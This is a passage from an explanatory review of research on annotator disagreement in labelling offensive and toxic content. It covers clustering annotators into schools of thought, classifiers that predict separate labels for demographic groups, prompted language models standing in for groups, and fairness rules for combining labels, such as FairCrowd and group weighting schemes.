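Crowdsourcing researchers call groups of annotators who understand a task differently "schools of thought". Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, asked crowdworkers to find ducks in photographs and inferred such groups from their answers. Some workers also counted grebes as ducks, and others counted geese as well. The members of each of these schools shared a mistake, so giving each school its own true label would make no sense. Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, studied questions with several reasonable answers and estimated workers' reliability without assuming that one answer is correct.

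More recent work applies the idea to subjective language. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) trained a model on annotators' behaviour without using any information about their backgrounds. They clustered its learned representations and only then compared the clusters with demographic data. This order is sensible because the demographic data can then serve as a check on the clusters.

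Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, use a simpler method that needs only the labels and an ID number for each annotator:

1. For each pair of annotators, take the items that both labelled and measure how far they agree beyond chance.
2. Treat low agreement as distance, and use a standard clustering algorithm to put annotators who are close together in the same cluster.
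3. Combine the labels within each cluster by majority vote, with another annotator to break ties.
4. Train a classifier to predict each cluster's label, and take a majority vote of its predictions.

The number of clusters is set to the smallest number of labels on any item, usually three, so it reflects the project's budget rather than how many opinions there are. A cluster can also end up with few labels. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one of the three clusters had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,000 training posts.

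The study covers 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. In 25 of them, the same few people had labelled every item, so each became a cluster of one. On the other 15, a classifier with a separate output for each cluster had an average F1 score of 64 out of 100, compared with 57 for a classifier with an output for each annotator and 53 for one trained on majority labels.

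Three datasets account for most of the seven-point gain over modelling each annotator. On the other 12, the average gain is about 1.5 points. Some of the rival classifiers also seem to have failed to learn. In the Mozambican Portuguese data, 66% of posts are neutral, so a classifier that always predicted "neutral" would score 26.5, the same score as the classifier trained on majority labels. In Nigerian Pidgin, always predicting "negative" would score about 24, and the majority-label classifier scored 23.5.

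A more basic problem is that the test labels were majority votes. A classifier that perfectly predicted the views of a dissenting cluster would be marked wrong wherever that cluster disagreed with the majority. The results suggest that clustering can help predict the majority label, but they can't show whether the clusters represent different perspectives.

### Six annotators and six comments

A small example shows what clustering can add. Three women and three men say whether each of six comments is offensive:

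| Comment | Ada | Bea | Cara | Dev | Eli | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A threat | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. A thank-you | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 3. Friendly swearing | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 4. Friendly swearing | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 5. A polite sneer | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6. A polite sneer | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |

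Ada, Bea and Dev mostly object to swearing. Cara, Eli and Finn mostly object to sneers. Each group contains both women and men.

If a project groups these people by gender and takes a majority vote in each group, 28 of the 36 answers match the label of the annotator's own group. That is hardly better than chance, since coin-flip answers would give 27 matches on average for any division into two groups of three. If the project groups them by their answers, 34 match. Coin flips would produce at least 34 matches less than one time in 2,000, even if the project tried all ten ways of dividing six people into two groups of three and kept the best one.

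The grouping also changes who looks careless, as it did for Joan. Cara matches the women's label on only three of the six comments, which implies a competence of about zero, but she matches her own cluster's label every time. The project also wouldn't have to ask annotators their gender, which many crowdworkers told Huang and colleagues they don't report truthfully.

Some of this better fit is automatic, because the method chose the groups to fit the answers. With six groups of one person each, everyone would match their group's labels perfectly, and we would learn nothing new from the labels. A fairer test is to form the groups using answers to some of the items and see whether they predict people's answers to the rest.

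Suppose that Gil and Hal join the project and click "no" on everything. They agree with each other on all six comments and with anyone else on at most four, so they look like a third group with its own opinion, and a per-group model would give both perfect competence. Some real spammers also repeat one answer, so they form a very tight cluster. Having the spammers in one cluster helps only if someone reads the group's labels and questions why its members answered "no" to a threat.

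The example is also unusually favourable because everyone labelled every comment. In POPQUORN, each person rated about 50 of the 1,500 comments, so two people would have fewer than two in common on average, which is far too few to tell whether they belong to the same group. Suppose there are two possible labels, two groups disagree on a fifth of the items, and everyone has a competence of 0.9. Two people from the same group would agree on about 90% of items, and two from different groups on about 74%. Telling these two kinds of pair apart with 95% accuracy would take about 55 shared items. A model needs fewer if it compares each person with a whole group, or uses embeddings to compare people who rated similar comments. DICES-350 is much better suited to clustering because every rater rated every item.

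### Stated or inferred groups?

NUTMEG can use either stated groups or groups inferred from the answers, since it requires only each annotator's group. But labels for stated groups, such as women or people in their seventies, don't mean the same thing as labels for inferred ones.

| | Stated groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What do women usually say about this comment? | What are the main ways people judge these comments? |
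| Extra data needed | annotators' personal details | many items in common |
| Finding more members | recruit people with the attribute | have new people label items first |
| Main risk | the group has no shared view | the group is spam or a habit of using the scale |

Groups found from the answers may overlap very little with demographic groups. Gürkan and Suchow found that demographics gave no clear insight into the cultures in their data on leaders. This fits the evidence that age, gender and race explain only a small part of how individuals label.

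The inferred groups seem more useful than demographic groups for building a filter that users can adjust, because a user could choose "hide swearing" or "hide sneers" without knowing which annotators felt the same way. But they can't replace demographic groups for checking whether a classifier reflects women's judgements. A cluster that happens to be two-thirds women represents people who object to swearing, and it leaves out women like Cara.

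Labels for inferred groups are also harder to check. A project that is unsure about the label for older annotators can recruit more of them, or ask an organisation that represents older people whether the result makes sense, but it can't do either for "cluster 2". Someone has to read the cluster's answers and decide what its members have in common, and they may be wrong. If the project calls Ada's group "people who dislike swearing" when its members really dislike informality, the name will mislead people who use the labels later.

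A project with enough data can do both, by clustering annotators on their answers and then counting how many members of each stated group fall into each cluster. This could show, for instance, that 60% of women and 40% of men in the project object mainly to swearing, which is more informative than a single label for each gender. To apply those figures to women and men in general, the project would still need to ask its annotators about themselves to learn how they differ from the wider population.

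## How can one classifier predict labels for several groups?

A classifier can predict labels for several groups by processing every text with one shared set of parameters and then adjusting the result with a smaller set for each group. NUTMEG and the clustering methods infer labels only for items in the dataset, but a moderation system also has to handle comments that nobody has labelled. For a new comment such as "Did your grandson type that for you?", it may need to predict how people in their twenties and people in their seventies would each label it.

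The shared part matters because small groups supply few labels. A separate classifier for people in their seventies would have to learn what an insult looks like from that group's labels alone. A shared model can learn this from everyone's labels, and needs the older group's labels only to learn where that group differs.

### Earlier designs

Davani and colleagues (2022) gave their model one output per annotator, like the raw-label model that Ivey and colleagues compared with NUTMEG. But annotators label very different numbers of items. Belay and colleagues point out that in GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, some labelled 3 and others up to 4,800. An output trained on three labels has learned almost nothing, yet counts as much as any other in a group's average. Annotators who join later also have no output.

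Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an embedding for each text, annotator and demographic group, and combines the three to predict how that annotator would label that text. The user then chooses a jury, such as six women and six men, and the model predicts the jurors' votes. Since members of a group share an embedding, the model can make at least a rough prediction for a new annotator.

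Fleisig and colleagues (2023) added the annotator's attributes to the input text. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) did this with a template, which put "Age: 36, Color: white, Gender: women" alongside the comment for one annotator. This needs no special architecture, and a profile can combine attributes in ways that never occurred in training. But the model can ignore the profile. *Beyond Demographics* found that a language model trained with such profiles mostly used them to recognise individual annotators.

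### Adding the annotator's group to the target's

Gupta and colleagues built SAJ-MTL (stakeholder-aware joint multi-task learning), a model that accounts for both the annotator's group and the target group. Giving every pair of groups its own output, such as one for Asian annotators judging posts about Black people, would require 16 outputs for four annotator groups and four target groups, and 400 for 20 of each. Many pairs would also have very few labels.

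SAJ-MTL has one module for each annotator group and one for each target group, so four and four make eight, and 20 and 20 make 40. It combines them by addition:

z = h + Wₐeₐ + Wₜeₜ

score = gₐ(z) + gₜ(z)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text, eₐ is the embedding of the annotator's group, and eₜ is the embedding of the target group. The matrices Wₐ and Wₜ turn the embeddings into lists of the same length as h, so the model can add all three. The result, z, goes to two outputs, gₐ for the annotator's group and gₜ for the target group. The model adds the two outputs' scores for each label and converts the totals into probabilities.

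Each label updates only the parts of the classifier that produced the prediction. When an Asian annotator labels a post about Latinx people, training adjusts the shared parameters, the Asian annotator module and the Latinx target module, and leaves the other six modules unchanged. The dataset has only 638 examples of that pair, but the annotator module also learns from the other posts that Asian annotators labelled, 3,530 in all, and the target module learns from all 8,956 examples about Latinx people. This works much like partial pooling, because predictions for rare pairs also draw on data from common ones.

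This saving limits what the model can represent if the outputs gₐ and gₜ are linear. The model can still learn that older annotators are stricter in general about comments aimed at older people, because gₐ also acts on the target group's shift. But each word's effect is the sum of an annotator part and a target part, so the model can't represent a case where "grandma" sounds like a sneer only to older annotators, and only in comments about older people.

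Gupta and colleagues tested SAJ-MTL on posts from Measuring Hate Speech. One version merged each group's labels for a post into one, and the other kept them all. They compared both versions with TextAug, which adds the annotator's group to the text as Fleisig and colleagues did, and with CondMTL, which has one output per target group and ignores who is labelling. Macro-F1 gives every group equal weight, and recall is the share of posts labelled hateful that the model identifies as hateful.

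| Model | Macro-F1 | Recall: Asian | Black | Latinx | White | Largest gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAJ-MTL, all labels kept | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| SAJ-MTL, labels merged | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| TextAug | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| CondMTL | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The gap narrowed because recall rose most for the groups where it had been lowest. This is better than narrowing the gap by making the model worse for Black annotators. SAJ-MTL still missed almost half of the posts about Asian people that Asian annotators considered hateful.

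These scores cover only the 23% of cases in which the annotator belonged to the targeted group. They don't show how well SAJ-MTL predicts, for example, White annotators' judgements of posts about Black people. The test set is also small. Holding out a fifth of the posts leaves about 124 for testing predictions of Asian annotators' judgements of posts about Asian people. If half of those are hateful, a recall of 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a gap of 0.17 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.23.

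Modelling the annotator's group probably did not produce the whole gain, either. White annotators supplied 76% of the examples about White people, so CondMTL's output for that target had already learned mostly from White annotators. Yet its recall for that target was 0.40, against at least 0.54 for SAJ-MTL. Something else about the design must have helped, perhaps that SAJ-MTL's module for White annotators also learned from their labels on other targets. Training SAJ-MTL with the annotators shuffled into random groups would show how much the real groups add.

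TextAug may have been at a disadvantage too. It trained its whole text encoder, with 67 million parameters, while SAJ-MTL kept the encoder fixed and trained about 626,000 parameters. Gupta and colleagues report using the same training procedure for every model, with a learning rate of 0.001. That rate is at least 20 times the usual one for fine-tuning such an encoder and could destroy much of what the encoder learned in pretraining.

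In practice, new posts don't come labeled with the group they are about. When Gupta and colleagues used a second model to predict the target group, with 77% to 87% accuracy depending on the group, SAJ-MTL's macro-F1 fell to 0.59 with all labels kept and 0.57 with labels merged. It still scored higher than TextAug (0.49) and CondMTL (0.45).

### Experts and learned weights

SAJ-MTL fixes in advance which parameters belong to which group. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, let the model work this out during training. Their model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts, which means that it contains several small networks and uses only some of them for each prediction:

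1. It joins the embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic attributes into one list, x.
2. A gate gives each expert j a weight, pⱼ, based on x.
3. The two or three experts with the highest weights each process x, and the model adds their results, h = Σ pⱼfⱼ(x), where fⱼ(x) is expert j's result.
4. A final layer turns h into a predicted rating.

Extra terms in the training objective keep the gate from sending everything to the same expert and encourage it to route groups differently. The gate also depends on the text and the individual annotator, so no expert corresponds to a single group, such as women.

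DEM-MoE predicts one annotator's rating at a time. The study measured the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on five datasets and reported it by attributes such as race and age. On the Kumar data, DEM-MoE had the smallest error for every attribute. On POPQUORN offensiveness, it led for every attribute except race. On a new dataset about doctors' communication, it led for every attribute except gender, where it tied with the best model. On politeness, it tied for gender and education. On DICES-350, it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model. Jury learning often came second but did much worse on the Kumar data.

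Xu, Derricks and colleagues conclude that DEM-MoE works best when annotators disagree a lot, demographics predict their ratings, and each group has many labels. Cai and Zafarani (2026) similarly find in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* that demographic information improves hate speech detection in some settings and acts as noise in others.

But DEM-MoE's performance may not come from its use of demographic groups. The model has an embedding for each annotator, and between 85% and 92% of annotators in four of the datasets (40% in the Kumar data) appeared in both training and test data, so it could do well by learning individual habits. Its results for annotators who weren't in the training data were at least comparable with those of the other models, which is encouraging, but testing a version without demographic embeddings would be a more direct check.

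The output is also a single number, which can hide disagreement within a group. If half the women in a project rate a comment 1 and the other half rate it 5, the best single prediction by squared error for an unfamiliar woman is 3, a rating none of them gave.

Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Disagrees*, try to predict the disagreement among annotators. Their model, DiADEM, learns an importance weight for each demographic attribute. It combines the annotator's representation with the item's, partly by multiplying them number by number, so that an attribute can matter for some items and not for others. Training penalizes errors in predicting how much an item's labels vary. On DICES, predicted and actual disagreement had a correlation of 0.75. The second test used VOICED, which Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework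 for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, describe as YouTube comments rated both for the raters' own offence and for the offence they expect others to take.

DiADEM's lead over other neural models at predicting each item's label is small, although Shetty and colleagues say that it substantially outperforms its rivals. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Toxicity Classification on DICES 3-class (item-level)* lists its accuracy on DICES as 67.8%, compared with 66.3% and 66.0% for two other models, one of which had a higher macro-F1 (38.9 against 38.0 out of 100). On VOICED, Wizwand's *Toxicity Classification on VOICED item-level (binary)* lists DiADEM first in accuracy, with 80% against 78.4%, but second in macro-F1, with 55.7 against 57.3.

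Race and age received the largest weights on both datasets, but they may not explain much. Xu, Derricks and colleagues also found that race was the strongest demographic predictor on DICES-350, but its coefficient was 0.56, compared with 1.35 to 2.53 for the strongest predictor in each of the other datasets. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that combining attributes improved predictions on four tasks, but that in some cases a single attribute did best.

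### Can a prompted language model stand in for a group?

The evidence so far is mostly against relying on a chatbot to answer as a woman in her seventies, although this would be much cheaper than recruiting women in their seventies.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues gave four language models a description of each annotator and asked them to rate items from that person's point of view. The models did better than a baseline that always predicts the dataset's average rating in only four of 20 comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B accounted for three of these, but its error on politeness was 0.93 points, compared with 0.85 for the baseline. The study didn't include runs without the descriptions, so the results can't show whether role-playing the annotator helped.

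*LLM-as-a-Demographic* made that comparison for 23 open models on offensiveness, politeness and the intimacy of tweets. It compared the probability that a model gives each of the five ratings with the ratings from a real group. The score depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two match. It ranges from 0 for the worst possible mismatch to 1 for a perfect match.

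One comment in the data mocks old politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Of four women, two rated it "not offensive at all", one gave the middle rating and one chose "very offensive". When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", for a score of 0.67. It would have scored 0.64 without a profile. The profile helped slightly, but with it the model predicted near unanimity among women whose ratings were split.

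Across the whole study, predictions made without a profile were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated annotators. Adding profiles tended to move predictions towards majority groups' real ratings and away from minority groups'. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where profiles with two attributes made it worse. A comparison of 11 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, suggests that the tuning may be the cause. The largest of the 23 models has 70 billion parameters, so today's best models might do better, but larger models in the study showed the effect too.

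Other studies also found profiles unreliable. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* found that profiles often failed to improve sexism labels and sometimes made them worse. Shetty and colleagues report that prompted models failed to recover the structure of human disagreement, even with step-by-step reasoning.

Researchers disagree more about which groups the models resemble by default. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treated each language model as an extra annotator and looked for the people whose labels were most similar. On three of its four datasets, the models' labels were least similar to those of men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to those of women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. But *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no general tendency to agree more with one demographic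 group. It measured how often a model's label matched an individual annotator's, which depends heavily on how much the annotators disagree with each other, so a modest tilt towards one group could be hard to see.

Simulated labels may still be useful as extra training data. Adding them to real labels improved DEM-MoE's predictions on offensiveness and on DICES-350, but not on doctors' communication. Labels from randomly chosen profiles helped more than labels from profiles chosen to represent different views, which suggests the benefit came from having more labels per item rather than from information about particular groups.

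### Keep every label or merge them?

Gupta and colleagues got slightly better results when they kept every label within a group. Ivey and colleagues found that cleaning and merging labels first improved predictions for politeness and made them no worse for offensiveness. The two teams asked different questions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

| | SAJ-MTL | NUTMEG |
|---|---|---|
| Task | hate speech | politeness and offensiveness |
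| Merged labels | each group's average or majority view | inferred with competence |
| Raw labels train | one output per group | one output per annotator |
| Measure | F1 | distance between distributions (JSD) |
| Test labels | from members of the targeted group | all raw labels, from new annotators |

The most important difference is how many outputs the models trained on the raw labels. The NUTMEG test shows that training a few outputs on merged labels can work better than training hundreds on raw labels. It doesn't show that merged labels are still better when the raw labels are also used to train only a few outputs, as in SAJ-MTL.

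SAJ-MTL also gains little from keeping individual labels instead of merging them. Its macro-F1 was 0.65 with individual labels and 0.64 with merged ones, and the scores varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between training runs. With a stronger text encoder, the difference grew to 0.70 against 0.66, which is harder to attribute to that variation. But Gupta and colleagues don't make clear whether they scored the merged version against merged labels or individual ones. If they tested the two versions on different labels, the scores aren't comparable.

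The recall figures suggest that the choice mattered so little because merging changes nothing when a group has only one label for a post. Keeping all labels raised recall for White annotators from 0.54 to 0.57 and left it unchanged for the other three groups. White annotators supplied three-quarters of the labels, so they were the most likely to have several on the same post.

The measures don't explain the results either. F1 depends only on which label the model gives the highest probability, so keeping a group's minority answers shouldn't help much. JSD compares the full distribution of answers, so it should favour raw labels. Each study found the reverse, which suggests that classifier design mattered at least as much as how the labels were treated.

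So the findings don't contradict each other, but neither settles the question. A fair test would be to train the same classifier design, with one output per group, once on raw labels and once on NUTMEG's labels, then score the two versions against the same new annotators using both measures.

### Cleaning the labels before training

These classifiers don't estimate annotator competence, so spam affects their predictions. Xu, Derricks and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats disagreement as meaningful, although some of it may be noise.

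Suppose ten women label comments like the one about the grandson. Two of them click "not offensive" on everything, and five of the other eight, who label carefully, find such comments offensive. That is 63% of the careful women, but a model trained on all ten would predict 50%. If the two careless women clicked at random instead, it would predict 60%. Random clicking moves a prediction towards an even split, while always clicking the same answer can change which label gets the majority.

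Giving each annotator an embedding doesn't solve this. Jury learning or DEM-MoE might predict perfectly that two of the women always click "not offensive", but in an average over all ten women, those two predicted clicks count as much as anyone's careful judgement. To correct the average, one would have to know that the two are careless and leave them out.

NUTMEG can supply that information. The simplest way to combine the two steps is to run NUTMEG first and then train the classifier on the inferred group labels, as Ivey and colleagues did. SAJ-MTL could use the same labels without changing its design, since its merged version already takes one label per group for each post.

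DEM-MoE and jury learning need individual labels, and any project may want to keep the disagreement within a group. In these cases, the project could train on the raw labels and weight each one by the annotator's competence. If Rose, with a competence of 0.9, calls a comment offensive and Walter, with 0.2, calls it harmless, the training target would be a 0.9/1.1, or 82%, probability that the comment is offensive, instead of the 50% that equal weights would give.

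Each answer's weight has to come from the annotator's overall competence, not from NUTMEG's estimate of whether that answer is spam. NUTMEG treats every answer that differs from the group's label as spam, so using that estimate would remove all disagreement within the group. Weighting by overall competence would still take some influence away from careful people who often disagree with their own group. NUTMEG would estimate the competence of the careful liberal in a mostly conservative older group at about 0.6, so that person would count for only about 0.6 of a vote.

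## Are per-group labels fairer, and whose should decide?

Per-group labels are fairer to annotators, because a group's judgement stays in the dataset even when other groups outnumber it. But they don't ensure that comments about different groups are treated equally. A moderation system has to keep or remove each comment for everyone, so someone must still decide how much each group's label counts.

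Fairness to annotators' groups means that the dataset represents the judgements of, say, older people. Fairness to target groups means that annotators judge comments about older people by the same standard as comments about anyone else. A project can have either kind of fairness without the other. If every annotator is in their seventies and treats jokes about all ages alike, the labels are fair to teenagers as targets but leave out what teenagers think. A project that keeps a separate label for each age group represents all of those groups, but they may all still be too quick to excuse jokes about grandmothers.

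### Fairness to the people who label

Part of the problem for dissenting annotators is that "bias" has two meanings. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes statistical bias, which is distance from the expected answer, from social bias, which is prejudice. A single-truth model can measure only statistical bias. It would count an annotator far from the average as biased, but if that annotator belongs to the community a comment is about and understands the comment better, the average may reflect prejudice.

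Scores can also change how people label. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) examines community-based moderation, in which users rate content and lose standing when they depart from the consensus. Over time, contributors with minority views rated more like the majority. The paper models this as a trade-off between expressing a real opinion and avoiding the penalty for dissent, and proves that the penalty increases conformity, most of all among the minority. Some contributors may have changed their minds. But annotators who know they will get less work if their scores are low have the same incentive to conform, and if they act on it, their disagreement will be missing from the labels given to any model.

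Scoring people against their own group removes the pressure to imitate other groups but adds pressure to agree with their own. A 75-year-old woman who finds the grandma comment funny would have a reason to answer "offensive". *Auditing the Auditors* proposes a scoring method that avoids this. It subtracts what is typical for the item and for the user, then gives more weight to people whose remaining deviations are steady, so someone who is always one point stricter than everyone else would not be penalized.

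No scoring method helps a group with no annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues tried three fixes at the modelling stage on HateXplain, and none recovered accuracy on the contested posts. They conclude that projects need better representation among annotators. That is plausible, but they couldn't test whether a more representative group would have done better because they didn't know who HateXplain's annotators were.

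### Measuring fairness to target groups

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, study what happens to target groups when a project combines its labels. Their measure is the demographic parity gap. Let A be 1 for items about one group and 0 for the rest, and let Y be 1 if the final label is "toxic". The gap is

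Δ = |P(Y = 1 given A = 1) − P(Y = 1 given A = 0)|

If a project labels 40% of comments about women toxic and 30% of comments about men, the gap is 10 percentage points. A method is "ε-fair" if its gap is no larger than a chosen limit, ε (epsilon).

MACE gives each annotator a single competence that applies to every item. Singer and colleagues instead let an annotator's skill, the probability of giving the true label, depend on the group an item is about and on its other features. Suppose 30% of comments about men and 30% of comments about women are truly toxic, and each annotator's skill is 0.9 for comments about men and 0.7 for comments about women. An annotator would then flag 34% of the comments about men and 42% of those about women. This 8-point gap arises without any special inclination to flag comments about women, because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones and extra mistakes therefore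 mostly produce false alarms.

Here a majority vote narrows the gap. With nine such annotators working independently, it flags 30% and 34%, a gap of about 4 points. Singer and colleagues prove that as the number of annotators grows, the gap approaches the one in the true labels exponentially fast, provided there are enough reliable annotators to make up for the bad ones.

Weighting annotators by accuracy may not be enough to make labels fair. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2023) reports that crowdworkers can be both accurate and unfair. An annotator who is right 95% of the time could make all their mistakes on harmless comments about the same group, and a competence model would still give their labels a high weight.

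### How a majority vote can widen the gap

Now suppose each annotator flags 55% of comments about one group and 45% of comments about another, and that every vote is independent. A majority vote makes this small difference much larger:

| Annotators per comment | Flagged, first group | Flagged, second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 15 points |
| 9 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
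| 99 | 84% | 16% | 68 points |

The same thing happens in elections, where a party with 55% support everywhere wins nearly every seat.

Singer and colleagues give an upper bound for this effect:

gap of the majority vote ≤ (0.469 / √V) × sum of the annotators' own gaps

V is the smaller of the two groups' totals of l(1 − l), summed over the annotators, where l is an annotator's flagging rate for that group. With nine annotators, V is 9 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 2.23, and their gaps add up to 0.9. The bound is therefore 0.28, compared with an actual gap of 0.24.

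The bound can fail because its proof assumes that votes are independent once we know which group a comment is about, whereas people tend to flag the same nasty comments. Suppose nine annotators each flag 30% of the comments about each of two groups. Each annotator's gap between the groups is zero, so the bound is zero. But suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of flagging any comment in one half of those about the first group and no chance of flagging the rest, while every comment about the second group has a 30% chance. A majority vote would then flag 37% of the comments about the first group and 10% of those about the second.

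Individual annotators' rates alone don't show how a majority vote will affect the gap. If all nine annotators agreed on every comment, a gap of 10 points would stay at 10. A majority vote narrows the gap when most annotators are right about each comment and any real difference between the groups is small. It widens the gap when most annotators tend to mislabel one group's comments.

### The FairCrowd correction

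Singer and colleagues' method, FairCrowd, adjusts the labels after some other method has combined them. It takes the estimated probability that each item is toxic and, instead of using a cutoff of 0.5 for everything, uses

cutoff = 0.5 + β/(2q₁) for items about the first group

cutoff = 0.5 − β/(2q₀) for the rest

Here q₁ and q₀ are the two groups' shares of the items, and β (beta) is the adjustment that keeps the gap within the limit with the least loss of accuracy. A positive β raises the cutoff for flagging comments about the first group and lowers it for the others, and the smaller group's cutoff moves further. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule that keeps the gap within the limit produces fewer errors.

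In the example with nine annotators, suppose there are equal numbers of comments about each group, the share of votes serves as the probability, and the permitted gap is 5 points. FairCrowd would still flag all comments about the first group with six or more votes, but it would flag those with exactly five at random, 26% of the time. Comments about the second group would still need at least five votes to be flagged. The first group's rate would fall from 62% to 43%, 5 points above the second group's 38%.

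The random step is necessary because nine votes can produce only ten different probabilities, so many comments have a probability exactly at the cutoff. As a result of this step, two comments about the same group with the same number of votes can get different labels. That might be acceptable in training data, but it would be hard to justify to someone whose comment a platform had removed.

Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on two datasets from earlier fairness research. The first, Crowd Judgement, covers 1,000 defendants in Florida. Each group of 20 people read about a set of 50 defendants and predicted which of them would reoffend within two years. The researchers compared Black defendants with all other defendants. The second dataset had 5,000 online comments from Jigsaw, typically with four labels each. For these, the researchers compared comments that mention a group facing discrimination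 with comments that don't.

FairCrowd kept the gap close to the chosen limit on both datasets. It also had better F1 scores than an existing correction that flips labels without using the probabilities, especially when the limit was strict. Reducing the gap usually lowered F1, but on Crowd Judgement, FairCrowd applied to a majority vote did about equally well at every limit. FairCrowd took less than two seconds, while a third method failed to finish on the Jigsaw data within 30 hours.

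Some aggregation methods produce probabilities bunched near 1, so FairCrowd first spreads out those above 0.96. As printed, the formula spreads them over the whole range from 0 to 1, which would turn some near-certain "toxic" labels into near-certain "not toxic" ones. This is probably a misprint, but the formula needs checking before anyone reuses the method.

### Should the rates be equal?

Equal rates of toxic labels are the wrong goal if comments about one group are more often toxic, for example because trolls attack that group more. Forcing the rates to match would mean leaving some attacks in place or removing harmless comments about other groups.

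Singer and colleagues' own mathematics supports this objection. They describe annotators who flag one kind of comment 80% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, whichever group it is about. If the first kind makes up three-quarters of the comments about one group and a quarter of those about the other, the annotators flag 65% of comments about the first group and 35% of those about the second. This 30-point gap comes entirely from the mix of comments, so closing it would require treating identical comments differently.

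A large gap seems more useful as a reason to read a sample of the comments than as something to eliminate automatically. Comparing mistakes, as Gupta and colleagues did with recall, is usually better than comparing rates, but it requires correct labels, which is why demographic parity is convenient for crowdsourced data. If groups disagree about which comments are toxic, someone has to choose whose labels count as correct.

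The choice of whose labels to use can change which posts count as toxic, and the direction of the change can differ by group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Asian people, Black people, Muslims and women. For each post, three members of the target group and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to that group. The two groups of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw in posts about Asian people, but for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, they more often saw harm where members saw none.

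Some of that disagreement is chance. If 70% of all people, members or not, would call a post toxic, two panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time. But members' and outsiders' ratings also differed significantly, and which of the two rated posts as more toxic depended on the group targeted. A system trained on outsiders' labels could therefore miss attacks on one group while removing harmless posts about another.

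### One comment, three outcomes

Gupta and colleagues propose a simple way to turn several groups' predicted labels into one decision:

P("toxic") = Σ over annotator groups a of π(a, t) × f(a, t)

f(a, t) is the predicted probability that annotator group a would call a comment about target group t toxic, and π(a, t) is the weight given to that group's judgement on comments about t. The weights for each target group add up to 1, and the system chooses the more probable label.

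Suppose a comment is about Black people, and four annotator groups have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 of calling it toxic. The label depends on the weights:

| Annotator group | Probability of "toxic" | Equal weights | Population shares | Target group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.8 | 25% | 13% | 100% |
| White | 0.3 | 25% | 60% | 0% |
| Asian | 0.4 | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Latino | 0.6 | 25% | 20% | 0% |
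| **Combined** | | **0.525** | **0.432** | **0.8** |
| **Label** | | toxic | not toxic | toxic |

If the other three groups keep their relative sizes, Black annotators would need a weight of about 29%, more than twice their share of the population, to change the second result.

The weights affect only this last step, so a platform can change them without retraining the classifier and can check which comments' labels would change. In their experiments, Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the target group and didn't test the other schemes. Testing accuracy couldn't show which scheme is right, because each one implies a different correct answer.

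### The case for each rule

Supporters of equal weights think a group's influence shouldn't depend on its size. They argue that under any other general rule, the largest group can win every disagreement, and members of small groups must accept standards they had almost no part in setting. But with equal weights, the result depends on how the project defines the groups. If the project in the example split White annotators into two age groups, each with a probability of 0.3, the equal-weight average would fall from 0.525 to 0.48 and the comment would become "not toxic".

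Population shares avoid this problem, because splitting a group also splits its weight. The argument for them is democratic, since each person counts once and nobody has to decide which groups deserve more. Fleisig and colleagues note that averaging opinions to settle a public matter goes back thousands of years, but they object that people aren't equally well informed about every comment and don't all bear the same consequences. A project also has to choose which population to use, because a platform's users, a country's citizens and the world's population would give very different weights.

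Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, simulated how population shares might work in practice. They used the Kumar data, in which 16,221 Americans rated the toxicity of 102,463 comments and said which ones a platform should remove. Women, LGB people and all three racial minorities they studied wanted more comments removed than men, non-LGB people and White people did. In each of 2,000 runs, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 moderators and, for each comment, let one randomly chosen member who had rated it decide whether to remove it. They then measured how much this lowered the average toxicity of the remaining comments, as each group rated it.

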